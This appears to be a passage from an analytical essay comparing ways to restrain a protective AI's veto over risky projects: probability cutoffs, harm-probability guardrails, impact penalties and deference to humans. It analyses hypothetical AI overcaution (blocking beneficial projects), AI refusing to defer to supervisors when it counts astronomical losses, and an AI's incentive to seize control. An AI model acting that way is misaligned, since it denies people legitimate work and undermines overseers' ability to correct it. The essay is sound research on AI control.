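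Reasoning does not always lead to the linear rule. When Claude Opus 5 was asked to choose between two funds for teachers' pensions, it noticed that the riskier fund had the higher expected return but rejected it, explaining that a poor result would hurt retired people who could not absorb the loss. But this was a reason to give bad outcomes more weight, and a similar argument about a remote catastrophe would support a veto. To keep a floor, an AI would have to find a reason to give the very worst outcomes less weight than their size suggests, and keep accepting it when somebody described those outcomes in detail.

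## Probability cutoffs, risk limits and deference compared with a bound

Training may fail to give a protective AI a bounded utility function, or the AI may reason its way out of one. Designers could restrain the veto by other means. They could tell the AI to ignore small probabilities, set a fixed limit on the chance of harm, penalise the AI for changing the world too much, or have it defer to people. None of these would block the same projects as a bound. (The figures in the examples are again invented, and the thresholds are arithmetic on them.)

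### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest rule treats every probability below some cutoff as zero and then maximises expected value. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have both defended versions of it. Suppose the cutoff is one in a billion and the AI otherwise counts lives linearly. The veto threshold is then the larger of the cutoff and b/(b + L). If the standing project might kill everyone now alive, the threshold is still 1 in 10,000. If 10^30 lives might be lost, the threshold is one in a billion instead of 10^−24.

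Kosonen gives an argument that supports such a rule. People often defend maximising expected utility by saying that it is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy in the long run. By that standard, Pascal should refuse Satan's coin tosses in her story, because he will almost certainly get only the pain. Similarly, an AI that blocks thousands of useful projects over dangers that each have a probability of 10^−18 will almost certainly leave the world worse off.

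A cutoff is a fixed threshold for the probability of catastrophe, whereas the threshold under a bounded utility function depends on the benefit at stake. The table gives the thresholds for a possible loss of 10^30 lives.

| Benefit of the project | Linear utility | Linear utility with a cutoff | u(w) = w/(K + \|w\|) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pleasant day | 3 × 10^−35 | 10^−9 | 6 × 10^−16 |
| One life | 10^−30 | 10^−9 | 1.7 × 10^−11 |
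| One million lives | 10^−24 | 10^−9 | 1.7 × 10^−5 |
| Ten billion lives | 10^−20 | 10^−9 | 10% |

The cutoff is better at leaving hobbyists alone, and it is more lenient than the bound for any project worth less than about 60 lives. For larger projects it is much stricter. The verdict also changes abruptly at the cutoff. At a risk of 0.9 in a billion, no loss, however large, can justify a veto, but at 1.1 in a billion the loss counts in full, and the AI would give up 10^21 good lives to avoid it. Since the AI's probabilities are only estimates, someone who wanted a veto could get one by slightly raising an estimate that was just below the cutoff.

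### How the AI divides up the outcomes

A cutoff also needs a rule about what counts as one outcome. Suppose an AI ignores outcomes with a probability below one in a billion, and a project has a 10^−8 chance of catastrophe. If the AI lists a hundred ways the catastrophe could happen, each with a probability of 10^−10, it ignores all of them. Irrelevant detail has the same effect. If the AI includes the results of thirty coin tosses in its description of each outcome, every outcome, good or bad, falls below the cutoff, and the AI has nothing left to compare.

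Kosonen's thesis examines several versions of the rule of ignoring small probabilities. Naive discounting ignores unlikely outcomes one by one, so it can ignore a likely catastrophe that is split into many unlikely variants. State discounting ignores unlikely states of the world, but someone has to decide what counts as a single state. Tail discounting orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends if they are improbable enough. This version suits a veto best because splitting a catastrophe into a hundred equally bad variants does not change their combined place in the order.

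All these versions are vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose that a project worth a million lives has a 10^−8 chance of losing 10^30 lives, and that its developers have a 1% chance of finding funding. Today the overall chance of catastrophe is 10^−10, so the AI wants the project to go ahead if the funding arrives. Once it arrives, the chance is 10^−8 and the AI wants a veto. If a veto is already in place, the AI will pay a little today to lift it and, if the funding arrives, pay again to restore it. If the funding never arrives, the AI has paid to lift a veto that would have made no difference.

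This happens because the rule violates the Independence axiom, which says that if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B. Kosonen considers such money pumps a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. The AI could avoid the money pump by sticking to its original plan, but it would then permit a project whose risk it now estimates at ten times the cutoff for ignoring it. A fixed bounded utility function avoids the problem because it satisfies Independence.

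### Cutoffs designed for AI systems

Stuart Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* applies a cutoff to an AI's whole future instead of to one decision. The agent considers every policy it could follow, each of which settles all its future choices. For each policy, it finds the level of utility that the policy has at most probability ε of reaching or exceeding, and counts any better outcome as no better than that level. It limits bad outcomes in the same way, then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. In effect, each policy gets its own ceiling and floor, determined by ε.

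With ε at one in a billion, an AI that otherwise counted lives linearly could permit about a billion projects that each had a 10^−18 chance of causing the loss of 10^30 lives. It would then block the next project, even though that project was no riskier than the others, because the total risk would exceed ε and the loss would count in full. Because the design works like a budget for total risk, it answers a commenter's worry about a self-driving car that ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000 and keeps overtaking into oncoming traffic until it crashes.

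Armstrong accepts that no realistic agent could compare all its possible policies. He shows that if the AI instead creates subagents that apply a cutoff to each choice separately, the best cutoff for them can be above, below or equal to ε, depending on the choices they will face. In one of his examples, a subagent is offered two coupons, each with a 0.75ε chance of paying out. The original agent wants both, since the chance that at least one will pay out is above ε, but a subagent with the same cutoff would refuse each in turn.

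Another commenter objects that the design contradicts the utility function it starts from. Refusing to give up 1 unit of utility for a probability ε of some outcome implies that the outcome's utility is less than 1/ε, and the utility function should already reflect that. Armstrong replies that the position of an ordinary bound is arbitrary, whereas his design places the bound where the probability becomes very low. This helps designers who cannot decide how much the worst catastrophe should count, but they still have to choose ε, and the design includes no method for choosing it.

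*Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes norms for AI agents that combine a cutoff for "rationally negligible" probabilities with bounded utility and calibrated prior beliefs. The combination is sensible because the cutoff would protect small projects and the bound would protect large ones. With the example function and a cutoff of one in a billion, the cutoff would set the threshold for projects worth less than about 60 lives, and the bound would set it for the rest.

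The preprint also claims that its approach preserves dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. A simple cutoff violates this principle because it leaves the AI indifferent between two projects that are identical except that one has an extra 10^−12 chance of catastrophe. The AI could use small probabilities to break ties, but it would also need to group outcomes by value. Otherwise, a project could look worse because its benefits came in a billion slightly different sizes, each too unlikely to pass the cutoff.

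### A limit on the probability of harm

Designers could instead choose a level of risk at which the AI must refuse. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm is above a limit C. The rule treats harm as all-or-nothing, so a loss of 10^30 lives counts no more than a loss of 10^10, and, as with a floor, nobody can obtain a veto by describing a larger catastrophe. But the rule ignores benefits. With C at one in a million, the AI would block the standing project over a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, a risk that both the linear AI and the bounded AI would accept.

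The AI also does not know which theory of the world is correct, and the probability of harm differs between theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee on which one unknown member is right. If the guardrail averaged the members' estimates, the others could outweigh that member's warning. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but some theories are much less plausible than others. The guardrail therefore ranks the theories from most to least probable, given the evidence. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If the probability of harm exceeds C under any theory it keeps, it rejects the action.

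Suppose the leading theory is 99.9999% probable and implies a one in a billion chance of harm. A rival theory has the remaining one in a million probability and implies a 10% chance of harm. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about one in ten million, well below C. But if α is less than one in a million, the guardrail keeps the rival theory and rejects the project, just as it would if the rival theory were certain.

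The mathematical guarantee can require an α that small. To be 99% sure that the guardrail always keeps the true theory, α must be below 1% of the probability the AI gave that theory before seeing any evidence. If that probability was one in a million, α must be below 10^−8. Far-fetched theories can therefore determine the verdict again, through their predictions of harm instead of the size of the loss.

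Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. They list limiting overcaution as their first open problem and suggest letting the AI learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

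*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that optimising would be risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually catches up with the best mentor's, and that its optimising policy will not cause any given simply describable event before a mentor does.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding it. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm.

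Measuring risk relative to inaction can prevent some disastrous vetoes. In the asteroid case, suppose the deflection that would save everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A fixed limit of one in a million would forbid the attempt, but the newer guardrail would allow it because it makes harm less likely. But Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding one is risky need separate analysis. A protective AI would often face such cases, because vetoes carry risks too.

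The new measure shares a weakness with CARA. For small probabilities, it depends on the ratio between two risks, so a rise from 10^−12 to 10^−9 counts the same as a rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 9%. To avoid infinite values, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small fixed number with that number before taking logarithms. If the number were one in a billion, the first rise would count for nothing, so their measure contains its own cutoff. They require a separate limit on the whole series of releases, since small risks can add up.

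This approach is attractive mainly because its harm predictor is not meant to have goals. Its developers would train it to predict accurately and would never reward it for the effects of its predictions. Unlike a bounded AI close to its maximum utility, it would have no reason to keep checking its work or to seize control. But the safety argument covers only the predictor, not the agents people might build around it.

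*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier work on the same design, treats strange scenarios in the opposite way from a cutoff. It suggests that the guardrail could reject any question with an extremely improbable premise, because the guardrail's estimates become unreliable for such questions. If rejecting a question also blocked the project, an opponent could stop the project by framing the question around an absurd premise.

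### Penalties for large impact

An older proposal limits how much the AI may change. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at some task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. They make u bounded, so that no success can be large enough to justify a huge impact, and leave R without a limit. The baseline for R is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

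A penalty of this kind works badly for a protective AI, because preventing a catastrophe has a very large impact. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1, R is the number of lives whose fate the AI changes, and μ is 10^−9. If a project is certain to kill all ten billion people, stopping it incurs a penalty of 10 but raises u by at most 1, so the AI lets everyone die. The same AI might well stop a project that threatened a single town.

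The designers could instead choose a baseline in which every project is already vetoed. Permitting a project would then count as the choice with an impact, and the AI would block large projects whether they were good or bad. If R grew with the expected number of lives changed, a 10^−18 chance of affecting 10^30 lives would bring a penalty of 1,000. A utility function with an upper bound but no lower bound has the same problem.

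Some of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of impact have a limit. One uses billions of variables to describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the designers would have to make μ large enough to outweigh anything the AI could gain from its task.

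Armstrong and Levinstein also discuss loopholes that would allow the AI to have particular large effects that people want. Designers could use such a loophole to exempt vetoes, but the penalty would then no longer restrain the AI's use of them. Later researchers have penalised actions that greatly change what the agent could achieve under a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on that work and replaces the fixed weight μ with one that adjusts during operation, which gives guarantees about how often violations occur. This method could help set the penalty's strength, but someone would still have to decide whether a veto counted as an impact.

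### Deference to people

Forethought advises against giving a risk-averse AI an unconstrained concern for welfare. It describes the current aims of AI companies as loosely a form of "constrained instruction-following", citing OpenAI and a 2026 document by Amanda Askell and colleagues. An AI with this aim would veto a project only when its instructions or rules required it to. People could set the acceptable level of risk for each kind of project and change it when they learned more. A story about 10^30 lives would not affect the AI's decision unless it persuaded the people in charge.

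Deference removes the protection when the people the AI defers to are the danger. If the AI takes instructions from a company whose own project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the company tells it to stand aside, a fully deferential AI will obey. The mentor in the Golden Handcuffs design poses a similar problem, because the guarantee about a dangerous event lasts only until a mentor causes that event.

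Rules that no single person can override would help, especially if several independent bodies had to approve any exception. But the form of the rule matters. A rule against helping to cause a catastrophe would keep the AI from working on the company's project but would not require it to stop anyone else from working on it. The wider the AI's authority to interfere with other people's projects, the more often it has to rely on its own judgement about risk.

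Another approach is to give the AI a reason to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or let a person decide. The robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences but has to learn what they are. It always defers to a fully rational person, but it defers to someone who sometimes makes mistakes only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what that person wants. A robot that is confident about what the person wants, and knows that the person is prone to error, has less reason to defer.

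This kind of deference depends heavily on how the AI counts losses. Suppose the AI assigns a 1% chance to the standing project being fatal. Its supervisors can investigate further and will approve the project if it is harmless, but they might also approve it by mistake if it is fatal. If everyone now alive would die in the catastrophe, a linear AI will let the supervisors decide as long as the chance of such a mistake is below about 1%. If 10^30 lives are at stake, the chance must be below 10^−22, so the AI will never defer to them. With the example function, the AI will still defer if the chance is below about 1 in 600. An AI that defers only when it expects to do better by deferring therefore still needs a floor.

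### Priorities that no quantity can outweigh

Benavoli and colleagues also argue for a stronger form of deference, in which an instruction to shut down outranks any task. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning enough of a smaller good can always outweigh a larger one. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one good to outrank any amount of another. The AI compares its options on the most important good first and considers the next one only to break a tie. Disobeying a shutdown instruction is then never worthwhile, however valuable the unfinished task.

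Deference to humans limits the influence of astronomical losses without limiting how much they count. If a human instruction to permit a project outranks welfare, a possible loss of 10^30 lives cannot justify disobeying it. But a probable loss of ten billion lives cannot justify disobeying it either, so the AI would be no better able to stop a reckless supervisor than any other deferential AI.

Designers could instead give preventing catastrophe absolute priority over every other goal. The AI would then veto any project that made a catastrophe even slightly more likely, including one that doubled the world's welfare. Its veto threshold would be zero, which is stricter than the threshold under linear utility. Such preferences violate Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is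 better than B. A bounded utility function satisfies it, so a small enough risk of catastrophe is always acceptable in return for a real benefit.

Giving instructions priority can cause the same trouble when the AI is unsure what its instructions are. Suppose it assigns a probability of 10^−12 to a message permitting a project being forged and the real instruction being to block it. If obedience outranks everything else and the AI minimises the chance of disobeying, it will sacrifice any amount of welfare to check the message. Designers could tell it to ignore doubts that small, but they would need to set a cutoff and decide whether a hundred different ways of forging the message counted as one doubt or a hundred.
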